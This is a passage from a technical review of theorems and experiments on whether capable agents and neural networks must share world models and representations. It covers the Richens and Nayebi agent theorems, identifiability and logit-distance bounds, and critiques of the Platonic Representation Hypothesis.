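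Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that can't fully see which state they are in, even agents to which every state looks the same. The goals concern the true states and have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all 50 attempts, and no agent can do better. The agent needs skill only to press the right button at the start, and it may achieve its goal without noticing. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, the extraction can fail, because the best policy doesn't depend on P in a world where everything looks the same. Cifuentes suspects that penalizing slow agents could also make the theorem false.

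*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) states the tasks in terms of observations and requires only a low average failure rate. Each test prescribes some actions, and the agent bets on whether a particular event will follow. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but the event has a 90% chance after one and a 10% chance after the other. An agent with the same memory after both histories has to bet the same way each time, so its average success rate is 50%, which is 44% lower than the best possible rate of 90%. An agent that does well on such tests must therefore distinguish the two histories in its memory. This result is closer to what we want because it constrains the agent's internal state as well as its behaviour.

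### The causal version

An earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), covers changes to the environment instead of new goals. The agent makes a single decision after seeing some facts, like a doctor diagnosing a patient from symptoms. Someone intervenes on the environment by fixing a variable or changing its values, and tells the agent what has changed. Suppose the agent's expected score stays within δ of the best possible under every such intervention, including random mixtures of them. Then its decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects the score. The model specifies which variables influence which, and how strongly. For small δ, its error grows in proportion to δ. The only exceptions to the theorem are environments whose parameters happen to balance exactly.

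The proof again uses the point where a decision flips. Suppose a doctor knows nothing about a patient except which ward they are in, and gets a point for each correct diagnosis. The best answer is "ill" whenever more than half the ward is ill. Now suppose we infect a random fraction of the ward. If the doctor switches to "ill" when that fraction reaches 37.5%, the disease rate without the intervention must be 20%, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. If we first force everyone in the ward to smoke and the doctor switches at 28.6%, the rate among forced smokers must be 30%, which is higher than 20%, so smoking causes the disease.

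This theorem shows that an agent must have some knowledge that the theorem about goals doesn't require. If two features of a state change at the same moment, the transition probabilities generally don't determine which one influences the other. As Richens and colleagues point out, an agent can therefore achieve every goal without knowing the direction of influence, but it needs to know the direction to adapt to every intervention. But the causal theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the relevant part of the environment, such as predictions. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this restriction. A later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, which *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites, addresses the case they left out.

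### One world model, two sets of concepts

These theorems don't imply that a capable agent has human concepts. The theorem about goals takes the set of states as given and constrains only the probabilities of moving between them, so two agents can agree on all those probabilities and still group the states differently.

A floor has nine tiles in three rows, numbered 1 to 9 from the top left. A robot can try to move one tile right or one tile down, and each attempt works 90% of the time. If the robot moves off one edge, it reappears at the opposite edge. Alice tracks the robot's position by row and column, while Bob tracks it by two sets of diagonals that wrap around the edges.

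| | First variable | Second variable |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Row: 1-2-3, 4-5-6 or 7-8-9 | Column: 1-4-7, 2-5-8 or 3-6-9 |
| Bob | Falling diagonal: 1-5-9, 2-6-7 or 3-4-8 | Rising diagonal: 1-6-8, 2-4-9 or 3-5-7 |

Either pair of variables identifies the tile exactly, so Alice and Bob can have identical world models and do equally well at every goal, at any depth. But "top row" is a value of one of Alice's variables and of none of Bob's. Suppose Bob stores his variables as six numbers, one for each diagonal, which are 1 if the robot is on that diagonal and 0 otherwise. Every diagonal contains one tile from the top row and two from elsewhere. Any weighted sum of the six numbers therefore has the same average over the top row as over the rest of the floor, so no linear probe can separate the two, although a nonlinear function of Bob's variables can.

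Alice's description seems tidier because a move to the right changes only her column, but it changes both of Bob's diagonals. A mind with limited memory would probably prefer her variables, and I expect real training to favour them too.

But that preference is an extra assumption, and it depends on how the robot moves. If the robot moved like a bishop in chess, Bob's diagonals would be tidier.

The theorem also leaves open whether the agent uses its model. The proof derives the probabilities from the agent's choices across many goals, but Richens and colleagues state that this doesn't show that the agent plans with those probabilities.

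We can bring human concepts into the theorem by defining its states in human terms. Let the states of a room be "cold", "comfortable" and "hot", and let the actions be turning a heater on or off. If Bob is competent at every goal stated in these terms, his choices encode how often a comfortable room becomes hot, even if he thinks in terms of molecules. However, this needs two further assumptions. The first is that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, which is false here because a comfortable room with warm walls is more likely to become hot than one with cold walls. The second, more important assumption is that Bob pursues goals about hot rooms correctly. To do so, he must already be able to tell which arrangements of molecules people call "hot", which is most of what we were trying to prove. The theorem adds that once he can do this, he must also have an accurate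 model of how rooms become hot in order to be competent.

The same problem affects Richens and Everitt's hopeful claim that people can always extract an interpretable causal model from a sufficiently capable and robust controller. The extracted model describes whichever variables the interventions act on, and people have to choose those variables before the extraction starts. The model is interpretable if people understand them.

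Nayebi comes closest to a theorem about shared concepts. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither remembers any distinction that the tests don't require, then their memories are the same except for relabelling. The second condition excludes agents that remember more than they need, as limited storage did for natural latents, but a more capable system has less need to limit what it remembers. The relabelling can also be as awkward as the one between rows and diagonals. And if the tests never depend on some human distinction, neither agent has to make it.

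### Agents that are strong in some domains and weak in others

To estimate one transition probability, the proof uses only the either-or goals about that transition, one for each value of k, so it doesn't require competence at every goal up to depth n. A guarantee about chemistry could therefore still apply to a system with uneven abilities, such as one that is excellent at chemistry but poor at dealing with people.

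The theorem applies only to agents that accept such goals. A typical game-playing program has a single goal, to win, and nobody can ask it to bring about some position at most 15 times in 50 attempts, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, however superhuman it is at its game. A system that takes instructions in ordinary language comes closer to meeting this condition.

Nayebi requires only average competence, which makes the assumption more realistic but the conclusion less useful for safety. The environment in the experiments has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. A model with an average error of 0.01 across them could be completely wrong about 20 and exactly right about the rest, and those 20 could be the ones in which somebody gets hurt.

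Irreversible events limit what these theorems show, even for an agent with no weak domains. The proof by Richens and colleagues assumes the agent can return to any state, because otherwise it couldn't attempt the same transition 50 times. Death violates this assumption, as does destroying anything irreplaceable. Nayebi's bets on observations don't require the agent to return to earlier states, but they constrain what it knows about irreversible events only if the tests include such events.

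## Theorems about what trained networks must have in common

Some theorems prove that a capable agent must know a lot about its environment, but they don't show how the agent stores what it knows. Other theorems use the form of a neural network's output layer, or the algorithm that trains it, to prove that two networks have the same representation up to a simple transformation. These theorems require a much stronger assumption about how the two networks' outputs are related.

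### Models with identical outputs

A language model turns a text x into a list of M numbers, f(x), in its last layer. It also has a list of M numbers, g(y), for every token y (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To score a token, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. This score, f(x)·g(y), is the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

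p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models always give the same probabilities, and one further condition holds, then their last layers differ only by an invertible linear map. The proof takes a few lines. Divide the probability of a token y by that of another token y₀. The sum in the denominator cancels, which leaves

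log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

Let f* and g* belong to the second model. Its probabilities are the same, so its log ratios are too, and each pair of tokens gives one equation between f(x) and f*(x). Take M pairs, and stack the M differences g(y) − g(y₀) as the rows of a matrix D, and those of the second model as the rows of D*. Then

D f(x) = D* f*(x), so f(x) = D⁻¹D* f*(x).

The matrix D⁻¹D* doesn't depend on x, so one linear map works for every text. The further condition, called diversity, is that some choice of M pairs makes both D and D* invertible. This requires more than M tokens. GPT-2 has plenty, with about 50,000 tokens and a last layer of about a thousand numbers.

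For example, suppose each model's last layer is a single number, f in one model and f* in the other. The first model multiplies f by 2 to get the log-odds of "hot" against "cold", and the second multiplies f* by 5. If their outputs always match, then 2f = 5f*, so f is always 2.5 times f*.

The proof doesn't restrict the layers before the last one, so the two networks can have different architectures and any number of nonlinear layers. The theorem therefore applies to the largest language models as much as to GPT-2. It is also the first theorem here that has implications for readability. A linear probe computes a weighted sum w·f(x), and if f(x) = A f*(x), that sum equals (Aᵀw)·f*(x), which is a linear probe on the other model. So if a linear probe can read a human concept in one model, a linear probe can read it equally well in the other.

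In the last layer, this rules out the puzzle of the robot on nine tiles. Alice tracked rows and columns, Bob tracked diagonals, and no linear probe could find the top row in Bob's six numbers. If both had to compute their logits as weighted sums of their own six numbers, their predictions could match only if they ignored the robot's position, because the only functions of position that both can compute this way are constants. Alice and Bob could still differ in earlier layers.

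The original theorem requires both models to have the same M, which models of different sizes usually don't. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement and the diversity condition. It shows that each model has a subspace of its last layer that determines its probabilities, and that an invertible linear map connects the two subspaces. The theorem doesn't constrain anything outside them. One of the paper's examples is a probe that separates texts by whether the model would answer "yes" or "no" to "Is the text written in English?" Under suitable conditions, such a probe exists either in all models with the same output distribution or in none.

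Humans have no softmax layer, so a human can't be one of the two models. The theorem lets us transfer a concept from one network to another, but someone still has to find the concept in one of them first.

### Models with nearly identical outputs

Two separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities. The usual measure of how far apart they are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average over inputs of

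Σ_y p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)].

The KL divergence between p and p′ is the extra loss from predicting with p′ when the true probabilities are p, so ordinary training reduces it. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that even an arbitrarily small KL divergence doesn't guarantee similar representations.

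In two dimensions, their construction places the labels' vectors g(y) on a circle of radius ρ around the origin, and each input's f(x) closest to the vector of its correct label. Shuffling the labels around the circle, and moving the inputs along with them, gives the second model. Every input is still closest to its correct label, so as ρ grows, both models put almost all the probability on that label and the KL divergence between them goes to zero. But the labels have different neighbours in the two models, and for some shuffles no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. When Nielsen and colleagues raised ρ from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for an exact linear relation, never rose above 0.001.

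KL divergence misses the difference because it weights each disagreement by its probability. Suppose two models both give "dog" a probability of 99.99% for some photograph. Of the remaining 0.01%, the first model gives "wolf" 99 times as much as "spaceship", and the second does the reverse. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.0005, but most people would say that only the first has a sensible concept of a dog.

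Nielsen and colleagues show that when each input has only one correct label, two models can both get arbitrarily close to zero loss and still have representations that are far from linearly related. This undercuts the argument for universality that all sufficiently good predictors must approach the same representation because they all approach the true probabilities.

They looked for the same effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object. In one training run, the cluster of trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another it lay between the cars and the horses. The test losses were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18), and the mean canonical correlation between the representations was 0.55. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, which isn't small, so the experiment shows only that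 equally good models can differ. Each representation also had only two numbers, which is very few for separating ten classes. On synthetic data, wider networks learned closer distributions and more similar representations, so the representations of large networks may be much more similar than the worst case allows.

Similar representations can be guaranteed if the measure of closeness between models gives unlikely labels as much weight as likely ones. The 2025 paper defines such a distance, based on how much the gap between two models' log-probabilities varies across inputs and labels. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of values in the last layer. When M is 1,000, this bound is uninformative unless ε is below 0.0005. It was also uninformative for the CIFAR-10 models.

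Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler distance. Shift each model's logits u(x, y) so that they average zero over the labels, and define

d² = average over x of Σ_y (u(x, y) − u′(x, y))².

If a linear probe on the first model gives the exact probabilities of a concept, then some linear probe on the second model gives them with a KL error of at most ½‖A‖²d². A is the matrix that computes the concept from the first model's logits, ‖A‖ is the most it can amplify them, and d measures how far apart the two models' logits are. So the error is small if the two models' logits are close and the concept doesn't depend on tiny differences in logits. Natural latents have a similar tolerance for error, but this result is about whether a linear probe can read the concept.

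A small KL divergence does imply a small logit distance d if every label always has a probability of at least some τ, but the bound on d² is 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor is more than 23 million.

Nielsen and colleagues tested the difference on images of birds. They trained a teacher network to recognize 33 classes of bird and to represent attributes such as crest colour in a linearly readable way. Then they trained student networks to copy only the teacher's class probabilities.

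| | Accuracy on bird classes | Accuracy of linear probes for attributes | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student that minimizes KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student that minimizes absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student that minimizes squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing would get about 3% of the attributes right, so the KL student has lost almost all of its readable attributes, even though it recognizes birds slightly better than its teacher. But some of that drop probably comes from poor training. The KL students were trained to minimize KL divergence from the teacher, yet they ended up further from it by that measure than the logit students did. Nielsen and colleagues haven't yet run the experiment on language models. They also point out that logits for very unlikely labels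 may be noise, so a student that matches them may be learning noise.

### A proof for deep linear networks

These results don't depend on how the networks were trained, but a theorem in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) follows entirely from the training algorithm. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) explains the proof in detail.

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in a row, with no nonlinear steps in between. The version in the theorem computes

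M_O W_D ⋯ W_2 W_1 M_I x.

Training changes only the W matrices. The two outer matrices are arbitrary invertible matrices that stand for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks, A and B, may have different outer matrices, widths, depths and starting weights. They may also receive different versions of the data, Z_A x and Z_B x, where Z_A and Z_B are invertible. This is a crude model of one network trained on photographs and another trained on their captions. Both networks learn the same target, a linear function of x plus random noise.

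The theorem states that after ideal training, every trained layer of A has the same representation as every trained layer of B, up to rotation and overall scale. In symbols, for any two inputs,

h_B(x₁)·h_B(x₂) = c · h_A(x₁)·h_A(x₂).

The loss alone can't make networks' representations match. If we multiply one number in a trained network's hidden layer by 10 and have the next layer divide it by 10, the output and the loss stay the same, but that number now dominates the similarities between inputs. We can also multiply the hidden layer by any invertible matrix and have the next layer apply the inverse, so almost all the weight settings with the lowest possible loss give representations that don't match.

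Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training algorithm, does distinguish between these settings. It changes the weights in steps of finite size, each based on a few examples. To a first approximation, this is the same as minimizing

average of ℓ + η · average of ‖∇ℓ‖²,

where ℓ is the loss on one example, ∇ℓ is its gradient (the direction and strength with which that example pulls on the weights) and η is the step size. Because the targets are noisy, individual examples keep pulling on the weights even at the lowest loss. Among the settings with that loss, SGD therefore favours those where the pulls are weakest.

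If we stretch one hidden number by a factor s, the layers before and after it contribute a/s² + bs² to the second term, where a and b are their squared gradients before the stretch. If a = 16 and b = 1, the total is 17 at s = 1 and has a unique minimum of 8 at s = 2. Balancing every direction this way fixes the representation up to rotation. Ziyin and Chuang show that the result doesn't depend on the outer matrices, on Z_A or Z_B, or on the layer. A and B match because each separately reaches the same solution.

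The proof concerns the minima of this approximate objective as the step size goes to zero. It doesn't show that SGD reaches them, though Ziyin and Chuang report perfect alignment in experiments on deep linear networks. The match between every pair of layers is also less impressive than it sounds. The intermediate layers match because they only rotate their input, so they do no meaningful computation.

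Ziyin and Chuang list six things that break the result:

- Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, balances the sizes of the weights instead of the gradients. The representation then depends on which version of the data the network received.
- Gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps and no noise, preserves certain differences between layers, so the result depends on the starting weights.
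- An invertible transformation of the targets changes the representation, although the same kind of transformation of the inputs doesn't.
- A network that gets stuck at a saddle point or local minimum can't match one that reaches the global minimum.
- If each network's data have features that the other's lack, and the targets depend on them, the representations differ.
- The shared solution may lie where the loss curves so sharply that SGD can't settle there with finite steps.

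According to a footnote, the network's errors must also be independent of its input, so the theorem doesn't cover networks that make systematic mistakes.

Real training violates several of these conditions, and real networks are nonlinear. Ziyin and Chuang note that measured alignment between real models is around 0.2, where their theorem predicts 1. For superhuman systems, the condition on the targets looks like the most serious problem, because training a system to do things humans can't do means giving it different targets. The theorem is more useful as a warning about the causes of convergence. Huh and colleagues suggested that networks converge because of greater capacity, a preference for simple solutions, or training on many tasks. In the deep linear network, convergence is instead a side effect of SGD, so changing the training algorithm could remove it.

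*Contravariance Theory* (2026) has a theorem for networks that use the ReLU, a common nonlinear step that replaces negative numbers with zero. It shows that if two networks are linearly related both just before and just after a ReLU, then the individual units that the task requires must match too. This is because mixing units before a ReLU can give a different result from mixing them after it. If two units hold 3 and −2, adding them and then applying the ReLU gives 1, but applying the ReLU first and then adding gives 3. Matching individual units would be a much closer match than a linear map, but the theorem assumes that the networks are already linearly related. The paper acknowledges that such relations almost never hold exactly and adds a version for networks that approach them.

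### Models of unequal ability

The closeness results get weaker as a system surpasses the people it is compared with. Suppose a doctor gives a diagnosis a probability of 60% and an AI system gives it 99%, so their log-odds are 0.4 and 4.6. If the system improves until it gives the diagnosis 99.99%, its log-odds rise to 9.2. This increases the logit distance and weakens the guarantee, even though the doctor and the system still agree on the diagnosis.

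Closeness is in fact more than we need. If one model's logits were always ten times another's, the two would be far apart in logit distance, but every linear probe would still carry over. A useful theorem for unequal models could assume instead that the weaker model's log-odds are weighted sums of the stronger model's, with a matrix C of weights. The derivation from the start of this section then gives

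f_weak(x) = D⁻¹ C D* f_strong(x).

Under this assumption, every concept readable in the weaker model is also readable in the stronger one, which can have any number of other concepts. The proof is trivial, so the result's value depends on whether the assumption is true.

One way to make something like it true is to ask the stronger model what the weaker one would say. A language model that predicts text well should be able to give the doctor's 60% when a prompt asks for a typical doctor's opinion. While the model answers that prompt, the doctor's judgement can be read from its last layer. But the model may not use this judgement when it makes its own diagnosis.

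Another approach starts from the stronger model's loss. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) splits a model's excess loss (its loss above that of an ideal predictor) into non-negative parts, one of which is the loss from information that the model's representation discards. As in Nayebi's theorem about memory, a near-optimal predictor can rarely confuse contexts that require different predictions. The argument doesn't need a second model with similar outputs, and the guarantee gets stronger as the predictor improves.

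For example, suppose "yes" should have a 90% chance in one kind of context and a 10% chance in another, and the two are equally common. A model that can't tell them apart does best by predicting 50%, which adds an average of 0.53 bits to its loss in these contexts. If they make up a tenth of all text, the loss rises by 0.053 bits per token overall, so a model within 0.01 bits of the ideal must distinguish them. If they make up a thousandth, the loss rises by only 0.0005 bits, and the model can ignore the difference. A model that predicts human writing well must therefore keep the common distinctions that affect what people write, but it may still miss rare ones. This argument doesn't apply to a system trained only on the results of chess games. When a softmax model does give higher odds of "yes" against "no" in every context of the first kind than in any of the second, the distinction can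 also be read from its last layer, because log-odds are weighted sums of that layer's activations.

Good performance alone doesn't guarantee that networks share internal representations. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that one network can outperform another and still have less informative representations. This is compatible with the bound on excess loss, which applies only to distinctions that matter for the predictions.

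*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) offers a statistical model in which stronger networks become more alike. In the model, every network's representation is a noisy version of a common signal, and stronger networks have less noise. This accounts for the trend that Huh and colleagues observed, but the model assumes that a common signal exists. If a superhuman system picked up signals that weaker networks don't have, less noise wouldn't make it more similar to them.

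The theory of weak-to-strong generalization deals directly with unequal models, and concerns when a strong student trained on a weaker teacher's labels outperforms the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a linear model in which the student has more features than the teacher, and examines whether limits on the student's features and training labels are enough to produce this effect. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) assumes that the strong model's knowledge already lies in linear subspaces, one for each task. To support this assumption, it cites work by other researchers, who extracted linear representations of more than 500 concepts from large models. That work is reasonable evidence about current models, but a theorem about superhuman systems would need to prove that they represent human concepts in such a readable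 form, rather than assume it.

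## Measurements of similarity between neural networks

The theorems that guarantee matching representations in two networks apply only when the networks' outputs are nearly identical, and the outputs of real networks seldom are. Their representations could still be similar for other reasons, and researchers can measure whether they are. Most recent measurements concern the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. Huh and colleagues based it largely on a score that compares which inputs are neighbours in each network's representation. In 2026, several groups challenged the score, the trend towards convergence, or both.

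### The nearest-neighbour score

One network may describe a picture with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, and no number in the first has an obvious counterpart in the second. Huh and colleagues therefore compare which inputs are similar to each other within each network. They measure the similarity of two inputs by the dot product of their representations, and find each input's k nearest neighbours in each network. The score is the average fraction of these neighbours that the two networks share. The same score can compare a vision model with a language model if the vision model gets pictures and the language model gets their captions.

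Here is an example with five captioned pictures and k = 2:

| Picture | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | Wolf, poodle | Poodle, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| Wolf | Husky, poodle | Husky, sheep | 1 of 2 |
| Poodle | Sheep, husky | Husky, wolf | 1 of 2 |
| Sheep | Poodle, wolf | Wolf, tractor | 1 of 2 |
| Tractor | Sheep, wolf | Sheep, husky | 1 of 2 |

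The models share 6 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.6, which is only slightly above chance. Each picture has only four possible neighbours, and two models with randomly chosen neighbours would score 0.5 on average.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with various architectures, training objectives and datasets. Models that did well on a standard set of visual tasks had similar representations, while the representations of weaker models varied more. The team also compared language models with vision models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more similar its representations were to those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models with representations more similar to those of DINOv2, a strong vision model, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

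The scores reached only 0.16 out of 1 with k = 10, so the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a sign of major differences.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" arranges colours by how often they occur near each other in photographs, and separately by how language models represent colour words. Both arrangements roughly match the one people perceive. This is evidence that humans share this structure too, though only for colour.

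### Three reasons for convergence

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why networks might converge. First, the more tasks a network must do, the fewer representations work for all of them. A network that only has to tell day from night can use the average brightness of a photograph, but brightness won't help it tell cats from dogs. Second, if there is a single best representation, larger networks can get closer to it. Third, networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to be stronger in larger networks.

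The capacity argument works only if there is a single best representation. In the deep linear networks of the previous section, almost any invertible mixing of a hidden layer leaves the loss unchanged, so capacity alone doesn't determine the representation. A preference for simplicity might, but then the same standard of simplicity would have to apply to both humans and the network.

Huh and colleagues also discuss limits to their hypothesis. For example, no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and models can't converge on information that only one of them receives. Huh and colleagues suggest that two models will align only up to the amount of information their inputs share. In a preliminary test, longer and more detailed captions raised the agreement between language and vision models. They also report that some fields, such as robotics, don't yet show the same convergence.

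### Agreement in larger collections

In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it, so two models can pick the same neighbour because there is no better candidate. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) by searching for neighbours in collections of up to 15 million pictures.

For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score with k = 10 fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 in the largest one. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The lower scores are still well above chance, but they mean that the two models almost never share the same closest picture. Pairs of models that process the same kind of input kept a stable score, so the larger collection doesn't make the test impossible.

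The score for language and vision also stayed stable when k was kept at 1% of the collection as the collection grew. The models therefore agree fairly well on the broad category a picture belongs to, but not on which items in that category are closest to it. Given a photograph of a car, for example, the vision model may reasonably match it with a car in the same pose, while the language model may reasonably match it with the same model of car in a different pose.

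With a million pictures, agreement with vision models also rose much less as language models improved than it had in the original test. Even with the original 1,024 pictures, the rise levelled off for recent language models. Koepke and colleagues found that richer captions don't produce fine-grained agreement. This is compatible with the earlier finding that longer captions raise the score, because a score can rise and still be far below 1.

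How much this matters depends on the concept. These results support the view that vision and language models share broad categories such as "dog" and "vehicle". But the models disagree on fine distinctions, like the one between a diamond and a good photograph of a diamond. Part of the disagreement must come from the inputs, since captions rarely mention pose. A system that receives both pictures and text might not have this problem.

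### How width and depth inflate the scores

Larger networks are usually wider (each layer has more numbers) and deeper (they have more layers). *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that width and depth both raise similarity scores even when there is no real similarity.

Width hardly affects the nearest-neighbour score. If two representations of n inputs are unrelated, the expected score is k/(n − 1), whatever their widths. But it has a large effect on spectral measures, which use all the similarities between inputs at once. The most common is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y be tables of two networks' internal numbers, with one row for each input and every column shifted to average zero. Then

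CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two representations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale.

Suppose X and Y are both pure noise of width d. The top of the fraction should then be close to zero, but each entry of YᵀX is a sum of n random products, which rarely cancel exactly. There are d² entries, so their squares add up to about nd². The bottom is about nd(n + d), which gives

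CKA ≈ d / (n + d).

With 1,024 inputs, noise of width 1,024 scores about 0.5, and noise of width 8,192 scores about 0.89. Real representations have more structure than noise, so the inflation is usually smaller. Gröger and colleagues prove that the chance level grows in proportion to d/n, the ratio of width to number of inputs, when this ratio is small. The models they compared had ratios from 0.19 to 8.

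Deeper networks can get higher similarity scores by chance, because researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. Two networks of 12 layers each have 144 possible pairs, while networks of 40 and 80 layers have 3,200. The highest of 3,200 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this with artificial networks made of random numbers. The highest CKA score rose as they added layers, although the networks had nothing in common.

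Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random one, and then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this 200 times, with the same shuffle for every layer each time. The resulting scores show what chance can produce for those particular networks. If τ is the level that chance scores exceed only about 5% of the time, a raw score s becomes

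s_cal = (s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. For instance, a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55 becomes 0.11, while a neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge only on local relationships, meaning which inputs are neighbours, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They found the same pattern for language and video models, although small video models showed little alignment however capable the language model was.

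A correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86 but still positive. Shi and colleagues also show that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so the trend's disappearance doesn't prove that global convergence is absent.

### Local or global

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, accept the correction but dispute the word "local". The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. Either difference could explain a trend that survives under the nearest-neighbour score but fades under CKA.

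To separate them, You and colleagues needed a global score that ignores distances. For each model, they connected all 1,024 pictures with 1,023 links, chosen to make the total length as short as possible. They then measured the fraction of links that two models shared. After the same correction, all 204 pairs of models agreed more than chance would explain, and agreement generally rose with capability. This score and the nearest-neighbour score ranked the pairs almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.968).

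They then changed both scores to account for distance. A shared link or neighbour counts fully only if the two models put it at the same relative distance, and a tolerance sets how strictly the distances must match. At a tolerance of 0.1, a 10% difference in distance reduces a link's weight from 1 to 0.39.

| Tolerance | Local agreement that remains | Global agreement that remains |
|---|---|---|
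| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The values in the two columns fall together, and the trend with capability weakens in both. So the groups agree that networks are becoming more alike in which inputs they represent as related, but not in the exact distances between inputs. The groups disagree on whether the shared relations extend beyond local neighbourhoods.

You and colleagues' evidence that they do is weaker than it looks. The 1,023 links always include the link from each picture to its nearest neighbour, and one link can be the nearest-neighbour link for at most two pictures. At least 512 of the links are therefore nearest-neighbour links, so a good part of the "global" score measures local structure, which helps explain why the two scores are so highly correlated. The disagreement over distances may also be less serious than the last row of the table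 suggests. The percentages are roughly what one would see if the models' distances for a shared pair typically differed by 10 to 20%, and a tolerance of 0.01 is very strict by comparison.

Koepke and colleagues have a different objection, which applies to both groups. The ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection, so even the "local" score measures broad categories. They think the local agreement that remains and the global agreement that disappears both reflect the same coarse overlap.

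*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the hypothesis until its supporters specify what counts as "the same" representation. If two representations count as the same whenever a linear map turns one into the other, almost any two will match as long as each input is represented by more numbers than there are inputs in the test, and convergence would be trivial. If distances must match exactly, models with different widths and training objectives will generally not count as having the same representation.

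### A linear explanation

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* suggests a reason why networks would agree on neighbours but not on distances. On this account, each object has a short list of attributes, and a network represents the object by adding up one direction for each attribute. The list is the same for every network, but the directions and their strengths differ. In a strong network, two objects are neighbours if they share enough attributes. A husky and a wolf share "four-legged", "grey" and "pointed ears", so they should be close in every strong network, but how close depends on how much weight each network gives to attributes such as "grey".

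The paper tests this with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that approximate a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These sparse descriptions often agreed across models better than the original representations. This is encouraging for readability, because an attribute with its own direction is a natural target for a linear probe, but it doesn't prove that humans have the shared attributes too.

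The paper also finds that models agree more on common words than on rare ones. The noise appears to be inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have about 10 times as much noise. The theorems were also weak on rare events. On this account, models should agree least where training data are scarce, which probably includes much of what a superhuman system would discover for itself.

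### Shared information and used information

Even a perfect similarity score wouldn't show that two networks use their representations in the same way. *Convergence Without Understanding* examines this with 16 language models from eight families and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. It uses 14 of the models for most comparisons and the two largest to check whether the results hold at a larger scale.

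The models were more similar on problems that most of them got wrong. The average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least 10 solved. If networks become alike because they represent reality accurately, we would expect them to be more similar on the problems that most of them solved. This was true in mathematics (0.76 on hard problems, 0.89 on easy ones), while for common sense the difference was negligible. The paper's tentative explanation is that on hard problems the models spread their attention more evenly over the words of the question, which makes their representations more generic.

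The absolute CKA values mean little, because each group contains only about 200 problems and each representation has thousands of numbers. With 200 inputs, random representations of 2,000 numbers each would score about 0.91. But the two groups are nearly the same size, so this inflation can't easily explain the difference between their scores. A nearest-neighbour score, which is much less prone to this inflation, was also higher on hard problems (0.645 against 0.584).

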